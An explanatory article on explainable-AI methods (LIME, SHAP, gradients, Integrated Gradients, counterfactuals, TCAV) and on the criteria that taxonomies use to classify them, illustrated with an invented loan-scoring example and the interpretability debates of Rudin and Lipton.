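# Taxonomies of explainable AI methods and the problem of anecdotal evidence

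## What is being explained, and by what means

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is machine-learning research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, what a trained model does or why it gave a particular output. Schwalbe and Finzel (2021), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace the abbreviation to 2004 and its popularity to a later paper from DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Methods have multiplied since. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, found 312 papers that introduced an XAI method at twelve computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Surveys sort these methods by criteria that often conflict, and critics complain that many are supported only by a handful of examples that look right. Both disputes are hard to follow without first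 seeing what the methods produce.

### Models and explanations

A trained model is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as the details of a loan applicant or the pixels of a photograph, and returns an output $f(x)$, such as a score or a label. Training sets the numbers inside $f$, its weights, so that the outputs fit past data. A model usually has far too many weights for anyone to read. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a small network to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and by their count even that network has 941 weights. The large networks of the time had more than ten million.

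An explanation can cover a single output (why did this applicant get this score?) or the whole model (what does $f$ do with applicants in general?), and the two can differ. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives a toy example in which a classifier separates points inside a triangle from points outside it. Over the whole set of points, the horizontal and vertical coordinates matter equally. Near two of the triangle's edges, though, the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate, so the overall explanation is wrong for those points.

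Nauta and colleagues define an explanation as a presentation, in terms a human can understand, of some aspect of a model's "reasoning, functioning and/or behavior". Reasoning means how the model got from a particular input to its output. Functioning means its internal workings and data structures, and behaviour means what it does overall, as seen from its inputs and outputs alone. The definition is deliberately wide, and does not require an explanation to be true to the model (faithfulness) or to agree with what people already believe (plausibility).

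Researchers disagree on whether "interpretability" and "explainability" mean different things. Nauta and colleagues treat them as equivalent to avoid excluding work because of its vocabulary. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, say that using the words interchangeably is a misuse. They define interpretability as a passive property, the degree to which a model makes sense to an observer, and explainability as an active one that covers any procedure meant to clarify the model's inner functions. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, draws a sharper distinction. She calls a model interpretable if its designers constrained its form so that people can use it directly, for instance by allowing only a few inputs or by forcing the output to rise whenever a given input rises.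 She uses "explainable" machine learning to mean building a second model afterwards to account for a black box. She would prefer that people call what the second model produces a summary of predictions, or a trend, rather than an explanation. The wide definition covers both approaches.

### A rejected loan

In this invented example, a lender's model scores applicants on income, debt and years in their current job. Every applicant starts with 35 points and gains one point for each £1,000 of yearly income. Each £1,000 of debt lowers the score by two points for someone on their first day in the job. This deduction falls evenly to one point at four years and stays there. The lender approves anyone with 50 points or more.

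The applicant earns £30,000, owes £20,000 and has been in the job for two years. At two years, each £1,000 of debt lowers the score by 1.5 points, so the score is 35 + 30 − 30 = 35, and the lender turns the applicant down. In a real model, such a rule would be hidden in the weights, but here it is written out so that a reader can check each method's explanation against it.

The lender could have avoided the problem by using a model that people can read. The classic example is a decision tree. An algorithm such as CART, from 1984, repeatedly splits past borrowers at the threshold that best separates those who repaid from those who did not. A small tree trained on the lender's records might send this applicant down the path "debt above £15,000, under four years in the job, income below £45,000: reject". That path is both the explanation and the whole computation. In 2009, Baehrens and colleagues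 considered decision trees the only classifiers that could give a reason for an individual prediction. Short lists of if-then rules work in the same way. Rudin shows one with three rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, using only age and number of past crimes.

Suppose the lender keeps the original $f$. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs nothing from $f$ except answers to queries. It makes many altered copies of the input and runs each one through $f$. It gives copies near the original a high weight and distant ones a low weight, and then fits a simple linear model $g$ to the results by minimising

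$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z)\big)^2,$$

where $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for nearness. A cap on the number of inputs in $g$ keeps the answer short. With text, the altered copies drop words; with images, they grey out patches. In the paper's opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it.

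For the loan, LIME would generate a few thousand hypothetical people similar to the applicant (for example, one with £29,000 of income, £21,000 of debt and two and a half years in the job) and fit $g$ to their scores. If these people are close to the applicant and spread evenly around them, $g$ has weights of roughly +1 point per £1,000 of income, −1.5 per £1,000 of debt and +5 per year in the job. A wider neighbourhood would include many people with more than four years in the job, for whom another year adds nothing, so the weight for years would drop.

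SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from a different question: how did the score get from a typical value to this one? It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players according to what each adds. Here the players are the inputs. One starts with every input unknown, reveals them one at a time, and records how much the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step can depend on which inputs are already known, so SHAP averages over all possible orders:

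$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

$F$ is the set of all inputs, $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$.

Lundberg and Lee average over the values that the unknown inputs might take. To keep the arithmetic short, this example replaces that average with a single typical applicant, who has an income of £40,000, debt of £10,000, six years in the job and a score of 65. The rejected applicant scores 30 points lower. The three inputs can be switched in six orders, and the rows below show the change in points when each input switches from the typical value to the rejected applicant's.

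| Order of revealing | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, debt, years | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| income, years, debt | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| debt, income, years | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| debt, years, income | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| years, income, debt | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| years, debt, income | −10 | −15 | −5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | −10 | −12.5 | −7.5 |

Income subtracts 10 points in every row because it enters the model on its own. Debt and years in the job interact, so whichever comes later is assigned the larger loss. The averages add up to −30, the full gap between 65 and 35. SHAP values always add up in this way, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They prove that only one way of dividing up the output has this property and two others: a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

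If $f$ is smooth, its gradient at $x$ gives the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. Baehrens and colleagues proposed using this gradient to explain single predictions. Its sign shows whether raising an input would raise or lower the predicted probability, and its size shows by how much. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) applied the method to photographs in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They computed the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, in one backward pass through the network, and displayed the sizes as an image called a saliency map. For the rejected applicant, the gradient is +1 point per £1,000 of income, −1.5 per £1,000 of debt and +5 per year in the job. LIME gave the same figures with a narrow neighbourhood because both methods describe the slope of $f$ around one point.

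A slope can mislead where $f$ has gone flat. Somebody with the same debt and six years in the job has a gradient of zero for years, although going back to day one in a new job would cost that person 20 points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed Integrated Gradients to deal with such cases. The user picks a baseline input $x'$, often a black image in work on photographs. The method then moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

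$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

In practice this takes between 20 and 300 gradient computations. Here too the results add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and $f(x')$.

With the typical applicant as baseline, Integrated Gradients gives −10 for income, −11.25 for debt and −8.75 for years. The total is again −30, but SHAP splits it differently. On the straight line from six years down to two, years have no effect until the halfway point, and by then debt has already climbed to £15,000. SHAP doesn't use those intermediate values because it switches each input over in a single step. In a starker example from Sundararajan and colleagues, $f$ is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to the first number, which is the smaller one along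 the whole line, while the Shapley approach attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective". They also claimed that their method was the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely.

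The applicant may not care how 30 points divide among three inputs. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the lender to approve. Wachter and colleagues open with a borrower refused at an income of £30,000 who would have got the loan at £45,000 (the loan example borrows both figures). To find such a statement they leave the model alone and search for a new input $x'$ that gives the desired output $y'$ while staying as close as possible to the real one:

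$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x').$$

The search raises $\lambda$ step by step until $f(x')$ is close enough to $y'$. The suggested distance $d$ divides the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies across the data, and sums the results. This distance favours answers that change only a few inputs.

Let those deviations be £15,000 for income, £5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job. Raising income to £45,000 brings the score to exactly 50, at a distance of 1. Paying debt down to £10,000 also brings it to 50, but at a distance of 2. Waiting is not enough by itself, since even after four years in the job the score is only 45. So the search returns the statement about income. That may not be the most useful thing to tell the applicant, since paying off £10,000 may be easier than earning half as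 much again. Wachter and colleagues make the same point and recommend offering several counterfactuals. In their law-school data, the method also revealed an unwanted dependence on race. Among the five students whose results they print, the counterfactuals for the two black students changed race as well as test score.

### Concepts in an image classifier

Input features such as income and debt mean something to people, but individual pixels do not. When a model labels a photograph as a zebra, people want to know whether the stripes influenced the label. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method for answering this kind of question.

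The user defines the concept by example, with a set of striped pictures and a set of random ones; in some of the paper's experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. Both sets go through the network, and at a chosen layer the user records the activations, the numbers that the layer passes on. A simple linear classifier then learns to tell the striped activations from the random ones. The direction at right angles to its dividing boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$. For each zebra photograph, TCAV computes how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

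$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v,$$

where $a(x)$ is the photograph's activations and $h$ is the rest of the network, from that layer to the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which $S(x)$ is positive. A score of 0.9, to take an invented figure, would mean that a nudge towards stripes raises the zebra score in nine photographs out of ten.

Any set of pictures gives some vector, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with fresh random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, the concept of stripes passed this test for zebras, and the colour red passed it for fire engines. Kim and colleagues also sorted pictures of stripes by their closeness to a "CEO" concept, and the top three were pinstripes.

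### Who asks, and what they ask

Developers were the first users of most explanation methods, which they use to check whether something is wrong with a model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a text classifier, meant to distinguish posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, that scored 94% on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with either subject. Debugging remains a common use. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for stronger foundations in explainability research, 52.9% gave debugging as a goal of a recent project, 58.8% gave understanding patterns in data, 58.8% gave increasing trust, and 8.8% gave compliance with regulations. The sample is small and consists of people who had worked with explanation methods themselves, so it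 provides little evidence about the people who receive explanations. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) cites an earlier survey in which organisations mostly kept explanations in-house for troubleshooting and did not show them to users.

The people affected by a decision have other questions. Wachter and colleagues write that an explanation could help these people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a different result next time. *Information That Matters* (2024) collected questions from people in this position, and many concerned the institution more than the algorithm. One participant wanted to know whether job counsellors would now have to perform better, which no computation on $f$ can answer.

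Besides the developer and the affected person, there is often a professional who has to act on the output. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment tool when first learning to use it, and later wants the reasoning behind its assessment of a particular patient. Its authors had interviewed 20 designers about 16 applications and collected more than 50 distinct questions that users ask.

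Regulators and auditors need explanations they can file and check. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that the formality and accountability they seek can conflict with the simplicity end users want. What the law requires has been disputed for years. Schwalbe and Finzel cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation as a legal reason for explaining models, along with a safety standard for road vehicles. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the regulation contains no binding right to an explanation, and that the word appears only once, in a recital without legal force. More recent work, such as *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), tries to match explanation methods to the duties in the EU's AI Act.

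Stakeholder roles overlap. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) divides stakeholders into developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and gives the example of a criminologist who builds a predictive tool, uses it for research and worries about its effects on society, and so belongs to three of the four groups. Finer divisions exist, and *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) objects to schemes that put companies and end users in one class when their interests differ.

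Scientists are a peculiar case because they often want to understand the phenomenon being modelled rather than the model. In drug discovery, where chemists have to decide how to modify a promising compound, Baehrens and colleagues used gradients to show which features of a molecule pushed a model towards predicting that it would cause mutations. The results matched what chemists already knew about toxic groups of atoms. But the gradient describes what changes the model's prediction, whereas a chemist wants to know what makes a molecule toxic. Rudin notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, as opposed to how the world works.

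## The criteria by which explanation methods are sorted

The methods in the loan example all explained the same rejection, but they needed different things from the model and gave the applicant different things to read. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) examines eleven papers that contain or discuss a taxonomy of explanation methods, and proposes a scheme that combines their criteria. Its six main criteria are the stage at which the explanation arises, its scope, the range of models to which the method applies, how the method gets its information, what kind of result it produces, and the format in which people see that result. Each criterion is easy to apply to most methods and hard to apply to a few. The hard cases tend to show that one label is being used to answer two questions.

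### Stage: ante-hoc or post-hoc

An ante-hoc explanation comes with a model that was built to be understandable. Nauta and colleagues say that the model and the explanation method are then the same thing. According to Speith, surveys commonly count models such as linear regression, decision trees, rule-based models and nearest-neighbour models as ante-hoc, provided they are not too large. A post-hoc method explains a model that has already been trained.

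The loan example shows why that proviso matters. More income makes up for more debt, so the boundary between approval and rejection slopes. An ordinary decision tree tests one input at a time, so it can only approximate a slope with many small steps. A tree that follows the boundary closely might be twelve levels deep, with 4,095 tests and 4,096 endpoints, or leaves. It is hard to say whether such a model is still self-explanatory.

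*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three things that people may mean when they call a model transparent. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand its learning algorithm well enough to prove, for example, that training will converge to a unique solution.

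A person can simulate the big tree for one applicant, but not as a whole. A clerk processing one application answers twelve questions, and since these concern only three inputs, the answers reduce to a range each for income, debt and years in the job. Nobody can keep all 4,096 such combinations in mind. Lipton notes that a tree's size can grow much faster than the length of the path through it, and suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the model and one on the work needed for a single prediction. He concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a deep tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The loan example supports this conclusion, since the tree would fill a book even though the lender's scoring rule it imitates takes only a few sentences to state.

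*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that researchers have no fixed protocol for measuring simulatability. Its survey asked people multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, whereas an earlier study measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's actual output. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, still uses Lipton's three senses and keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their depth.

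The big tree does better on decomposability, because each of its questions is in plain English ("is the debt above £15,000?"). A small tree can have the opposite problem. *Interpretability in ML*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a three-level tree that classifies images of digits by the brightness of single pixels. Anyone can follow three questions, but it is not at all clear why training picked those pixels. The tree was right for 50% of the images, much better than a tree of the same size that used features people can name, such as the number of corners.

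Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arrange the three senses as nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable. On their account, as a tree grows it first stops being simulatable, then decomposable, and ends up only algorithmically transparent. This describes the lender's tree reasonably well. It fits the pixel tree only if one denies that this tree is simulatable, although anyone could work out its output by hand.

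They also use "algorithmic transparency" differently from Lipton, to mean that a user can follow how the model gets from input to output. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) does the same, and gives the example of a nearest-neighbour model, which finds the most similar past case and copies its label. In Lipton's sense, which is about training, the big tree is only partly transparent. CART adds one split at a time, and each step is easy to follow, but one may still be unable to predict the result. Rudin points out that algorithms of this kind do not search for the best tree overall and may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Small changes in the training data can also produce a completely different tree.

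None of the three senses is about access to the model. Speith avoids the common label "transparent" for ante-hoc models because a neural network whose weights are all available could be called transparent, yet hardly anyone could understand it. A model can also be understandable but secret. Rudin distinguishes black boxes that are too complicated to understand from those that are merely secret, and she puts COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, in the second group. Based on its documentation, she thinks people could interpret the model if its owner published it.

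If the lender shows the rejected applicant the path through the big tree, the explanation is ante-hoc, because the model computes its decision by following that path. An overview of all 4,096 leaves would probably require a post-hoc method, and Speith accepts that oversized ante-hoc models may need one. Stage is therefore better understood as a property of an explanation than of a family of models.

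Rudin describes a type of model that uses this difference. It rejects an applicant if any condition on a list holds, such as a short credit history combined with a bad past trade. The list may contain hundreds of conditions, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one that applied, since any one is enough for rejection regardless of what else is in the file. An approval can't be justified this way, because the lender would have to show that none of the conditions held. Rudin's example assumes that nobody will ask for that.

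### Whether readable models are less accurate

People would have much less use for post-hoc methods if readable models predicted as well as opaque ones, but many assume that readable models predict worse. *The Price of Interpretability* (2019) describes practitioners who hesitate to give up the accuracy of a black box and prefer to explain it afterwards. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

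She criticises a chart in DARPA's announcement of its XAI programme that shows learning methods becoming less explainable as they become more accurate. The chart is not based on any data, and its axes have no units. She also doubts that a fair comparison could produce such a curve, since it might mean comparing CART, from 1984, with a deep network from 2018.

Rudin's positive evidence comes mostly from data in which each input is meaningful on its own, such as loan records. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed dataset. The researchers gained much more by interpreting the results to find and correct faults in the data, and their most accurate models had few inputs. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition asking entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that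 interpretable models did just as well on that data, and that one of them won a prize.

She also compares COMPAS with the earlier three-rule list, which was produced by CORELS, an algorithm that searches for the best short rule list. COMPAS can require more than 130 inputs, while the list needs two or three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates. This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS but weaker evidence about machine learning, because Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS by hand. She also cites more relevant studies, in which interpretable and standard machine-learning tools predicted reoffending about equally well.

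Why should accurate and readable models exist at all? Rudin's answer relies on the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

$$R_\varepsilon=\{f:\ \mathrm{error}(f)\le \mathrm{error}(f^*)+\varepsilon\}.$$

Here $f^*$ is the most accurate model and $\varepsilon$ is a small margin. Because the dataset is finite, many models that work quite differently may fit it almost equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, though Rudin only suspects that large sets are common and concedes that the simple models in them may be hard to find.

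CORELS conducts this search by minimising

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}.$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, the algorithm will add a rule only if the rule lowers the training error by at least one percentage point. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list but can leave more errors. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey that Rudin co-wrote three years later, accepts that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity (the use of few inputs or rules), particularly in very small models. It denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and it leaves each field to define interpretability.

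Interpretability usually includes sparsity for loan records but usually not for photographs, because a classifier that used only a few pixels would be no easier to understand. Rudin's solution for photographs is a prototype network, which compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the weighted similarities. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Prototype networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they build on. However, the ordinary network inside still determines what counts as similar, and nobody could simulate that part in Lipton's sense.

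For tabular data with meaningful inputs, Rudin makes a strong case for at least trying a readable model before assuming it will be less accurate. For images and sound, where she agrees that neural networks have the advantage, she offers a weaker form of interpretability than a small tree provides. Lipton points out that linear models often match deep networks only after someone has heavily engineered their inputs. The weights are then simple, but the inputs are no longer intuitive.

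### Scope: local or global

A local explanation covers one output, and a global one covers the whole model. Nauta and colleagues found that most of the methods they reviewed explain single predictions. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) warns that most available methods are at best reliable locally and misleading globally. For example, LIME's explanation for the rejected applicant gives five points for each further year in the job, but after four years another year adds nothing. Lipton similarly notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

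Still, as Nauta and colleagues recognise, one can pool local explanations into a global one, though the result depends on the pooling method. Suppose a second applicant earns £50,000, owes £10,000 and has been in the job for eight years. Only income changes this person's score relative to the typical applicant in the earlier example. The table pools the two applicants' SHAP values.

| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
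|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | −10 | −12.5 | −7.5 |
| Second applicant | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | −6.25 | −3.75 |
| Average ignoring signs | 10 | 6.25 | 3.75 |

Income moved both scores by ten points, but in opposite directions, so the plain average makes it look irrelevant. Averaging the effects without their signs ranks income first but loses the direction of each effect. Neither row shows that additional years have no effect after four, and both rows would change with a different second applicant. Averages over thousands of applicants would be more stable, but they would still describe the model's behaviour on a particular population. Anyone who presents such a result as global should say which applicants were included.

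Other explanations cover a group from the start. Speith mentions a proposal for a category between local and global, the cohort. The loan example has an obvious one. Everybody with at least four years in the job loses one point per £1,000 of debt, so with income and debt in thousands of pounds their score is

$$35+\text{income}-\text{debt}.$$

This is exact for everyone in the group but wrong for the rejected applicant, who has been in the job for only two years. TCAV also belongs here. It computes a local result for each zebra photograph and reports the share that are positive. That share does not measure how stripes affect the score for tigers.

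The boundaries of the cohort category are vague. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define local explanations as explanations of simpler parts of the space of possible inputs, so they could call the formula for long-serving applicants local. LIME, which is usually called local, fits its linear model to a neighbourhood and so covers a small group of hypothetical people. Stating the inputs for which an explanation is supposed to hold is more useful here than calling it "local".

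Scope can also refer to how much of the model an explanation shows. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) divides global understanding into grasping the whole model at once and grasping it module by module. It equates the first with Lipton's simulatability and the second with decomposability. The explanation "Each £1,000 of income adds one point" is global in the modular sense because it is true of every applicant but leaves out debt.

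### Applicability: model-agnostic or model-specific

A model-agnostic method works on any model through its inputs and outputs, while a model-specific one works only on a certain kind of model. Speith applies this criterion only to post-hoc methods, since an ante-hoc explanation is already tied to its model. LIME is model-agnostic because it needs only the outputs a model gives for chosen inputs. TCAV is model-specific because it needs a network with layers, where it uses the activations at one layer and the gradient of the output with respect to them.

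Integrated Gradients and plain gradients are harder to classify. They require no particular architecture and can be calculated for the lender's scoring rule, which is not a neural network. But they need a model whose output changes smoothly. In the small decision tree from the loan example, a slight change in any of the rejected applicant's inputs leaves the decision unchanged, so all three gradients are zero. They can still be calculated, but they are of no use here, because a large enough raise would take this person off the rejection path.

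Speith notes that some authors have proposed a middle category, "model-class specific", and gradient methods fit it well if the class is models with useful gradients. Even so, the label leaves open what access the user has. An applicant who can only fill in the lender's online form sees scores and no gradients. That applicant could still estimate a gradient by raising one input slightly and recording the change:

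$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\approx\frac{f(x_1,\dots,x_i+h,\dots,x_n)-f(x)}{h}.$$

For the loan, this takes four queries, one for the original input and one for each altered copy. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values and would need 150,529 queries. Someone with access to the network can get every gradient in one backward pass. Integrated Gradients would repeat the procedure at 20 or more points, so an explanation that is model-agnostic in principle can be impractical to compute from queries alone.

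It therefore helps to ask separately what kind of model a method works on and whether the user needs access to the model's outputs, gradients or activations. Even a model-agnostic method requires the user to be able to query the model. Rudin notes that outsiders may not be able to query a proprietary model. They could then use neither LIME nor TCAV.

### Functioning: how the method gets its information

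Speith admits that "functioning" is hard to define precisely, but uses it to mean roughly how a method extracts information from a model. The proposed scheme has four categories. A method may perturb inputs and record how the output changes, as LIME does. It may exploit the model's structure, as gradient methods do when they trace the output back through the network. It may alter the architecture, for instance by replacing one kind of layer with another. Or it may combine explanations from other methods, which Speith calls meta-explanation.

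SHAP perturbs inputs by switching them between known and unknown, and a counterfactual search does so by changing them until the decision changes. Integrated Gradients uses both perturbation and gradients, because it feeds the model a series of altered inputs between the baseline and the real input and takes a gradient at each. Classifying it under only one of these principles would leave out the other.

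Altering the architecture is a more serious problem, because the method then explains a different model. The prototype network, for example, is made by adding a layer of prototypes to an existing network and training the result. Its explanations are ante-hoc for the new network, but they don't explain the old one, even if the two are equally accurate. Two models that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of cases, since their mistakes may not overlap. A bank that used the old model to turn people down cannot account for those decisions by explaining the new one.

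Speith concedes that a meta-explanation could be regarded as a product rather than a way of functioning. Averaging SHAP values over many applicants doesn't use the model again, and it produces another set of scores for the inputs. The category is useful mainly as a reminder that such a result depends on the explanations that went into it, and that averaging won't correct an error they all share.

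### Result: attributions, surrogates and examples

A method can produce a feature attribution, a surrogate model or examples. Feature attributions give each input a score, and Nauta and colleagues found them to be the most common type of explanation. A surrogate is a simpler model that imitates the original. Examples are real or constructed cases that people can compare with the one in question. Lipton describes a 1999 method that takes a trained network and finds the past cases whose internal activations are closest to those of the new case. A doctor could then see which earlier tumours the model treats as similar to the present one.

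These categories overlap, and Speith's scheme allows a method to have more than one. LIME fits a linear surrogate, but people usually read the list of its weights, which is an attribution. The surrogate still matters because it can give similar outputs to the original while using different inputs. Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race as a stand-in for them. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond those correlations, and that ProPublica should not have assumed that both models used the same inputs.

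Counterfactual explanations seem to need a category of their own, but Nauta and colleagues, who distinguish 14 types of explanation, decline to give them one. In their view, a counterfactual answers a different type of question but still does so by means of one of the other types. The loan bears this out. The search found that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, and the lender could present that finding in several ways:

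- as an example: a hypothetical applicant who earns £45,000, owes £20,000, has been in the job for two years and gets the loan;
- as a list of changes, one per input: income +£15,000, debt £0, years in the job 0;
- as a rule: with this debt and this time in the job, approve if income is at least £45,000;
- as a sentence: "You would have got the loan if you had earned £45,000."

All four carry the same information, and "counterfactual" refers to the question they answer rather than to any one of them. The question matters because the list of changes looks like a feature attribution but means something else. SHAP gave debt the largest share of the shortfall, 12.5 of the 30 points, yet the counterfactual leaves debt unchanged. SHAP divides up the gap between this applicant and a typical one, while the counterfactual is a nearby set of changes that would put the applicant over the threshold.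 An applicant who took the SHAP values as advice would know that debt had hurt the application, but not how much of it to pay off.

Even as advice, the nearest counterfactual may not be the easiest one to act on, as the loan example showed. Rudin adds that it is difficult to find out how hard each change would be for the applicant, and that this can change along the way, for example if a raise turns out harder to get than expected. Recording the question separately would at least stop people from comparing answers to different questions, though treating counterfactuals as a separate type of result would not solve the problem.

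TCAV also fits awkwardly into the list of results. The user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and TCAV returns a score for that concept, which is not an input to the network. Nauta and colleagues require only that a feature appear in the explanation, so a concept score can count as an attribution under their definition.

### Output format: numbers, rules, text, pictures and mixtures

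*Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods through Their Output Formats* (Vilone and Longo, 2021) sorts methods by the format of the explanation people see, which can be numbers, rules, text, pictures or a mixture. The same result can appear in more than one format. For example, the rejected applicant's SHAP values can be shown as numbers or as a heatmap in which darker cells represent larger values.

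| | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | −10 | −12.5 | −7.5 |
| Heatmap | ▓▓▓▓ | ████ | ▒▒▒▒ |

The heatmap shows at a glance that debt weighed most, but not that the scores were negative or that they add up to −30. A table of numbers is better for three inputs, but hardly anyone could use one for a photograph with 150,528 scores, so a picture is better there.

The way scores are drawn as a picture can change the message. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps leave out the sign of each gradient, so a pixel that would raise the class score looks the same as one that would lower it. Similarly, if software gives the darkest shade to the highest score in each map, a map whose scores are all tiny looks as striking as one with some large scores.

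A method's format is separate from its result, so its usual format can simply reflect where people use it. According to Speith's comparison, Vilone and Longo class SHAP as numerical and Integrated Gradients as visual, although both methods return one score per input and either could appear in the other's format. Nauta and colleagues treat heatmaps and feature importance as separate types of explanation because they grouped types partly by how researchers would evaluate them.

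An explanation's format affects what people understand from it, even when the content stays the same. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite an experiment on communicating the results of a regression model. People estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when the information came as probabilities and in 46% when it came as natural frequencies (counts such as "3 out of 10 people"). Speith suggests that numbers may not suit laypeople and that text, which takes time to read, may not suit quick decisions.

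Textual explanations need particular care because readers can tell little from the text about how it was produced. The sentence about earning £45,000 could come from a template filled in with the result of a counterfactual search, in which case it is as reliable as the search. Lipton describes a different arrangement, in which one model plays a game and a second model, trained to reproduce human players' explanations, explains the first model's strategy. The second model's explanations may sound plausible without describing how the first model chose its moves. Both systems would count as textual, and only the functioning criterion separates them.

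### Six methods on six criteria

The table classifies the methods from the loan and image examples by all six criteria. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients share a row because they differ only in functioning. The tree is small, and three of its entries (applicability, functioning and result) fall outside the usual categories, which suit post-hoc methods better. The table lists each method's usual output format, but most of these methods could use others.

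| Method | Stage | Scope | Applicability | Functioning | Result | Output format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decision tree | Ante-hoc | Global; each path is local | Does not apply | None needed: people read the model | The model itself | Rules or a diagram |
| LIME | Post-hoc | Local (a neighbourhood) | Model-agnostic | Perturbs inputs | Surrogate, usually read as an attribution | Mixed: weights, highlighted words or image patches |
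| SHAP | Post-hoc | Local; global if pooled | Model-agnostic | Perturbs inputs | Feature attribution | Numbers |
| Gradients and Integrated Gradients | Post-hoc | Local | Models with useful gradients | Exploits structure; Integrated Gradients also perturbs inputs | Feature attribution | Numbers for tables, heatmaps for images |
| Counterfactual explanation | Post-hoc | Local | Model-agnostic, if the search uses only outputs | Perturbs inputs | Example, or a list of changes | Text |
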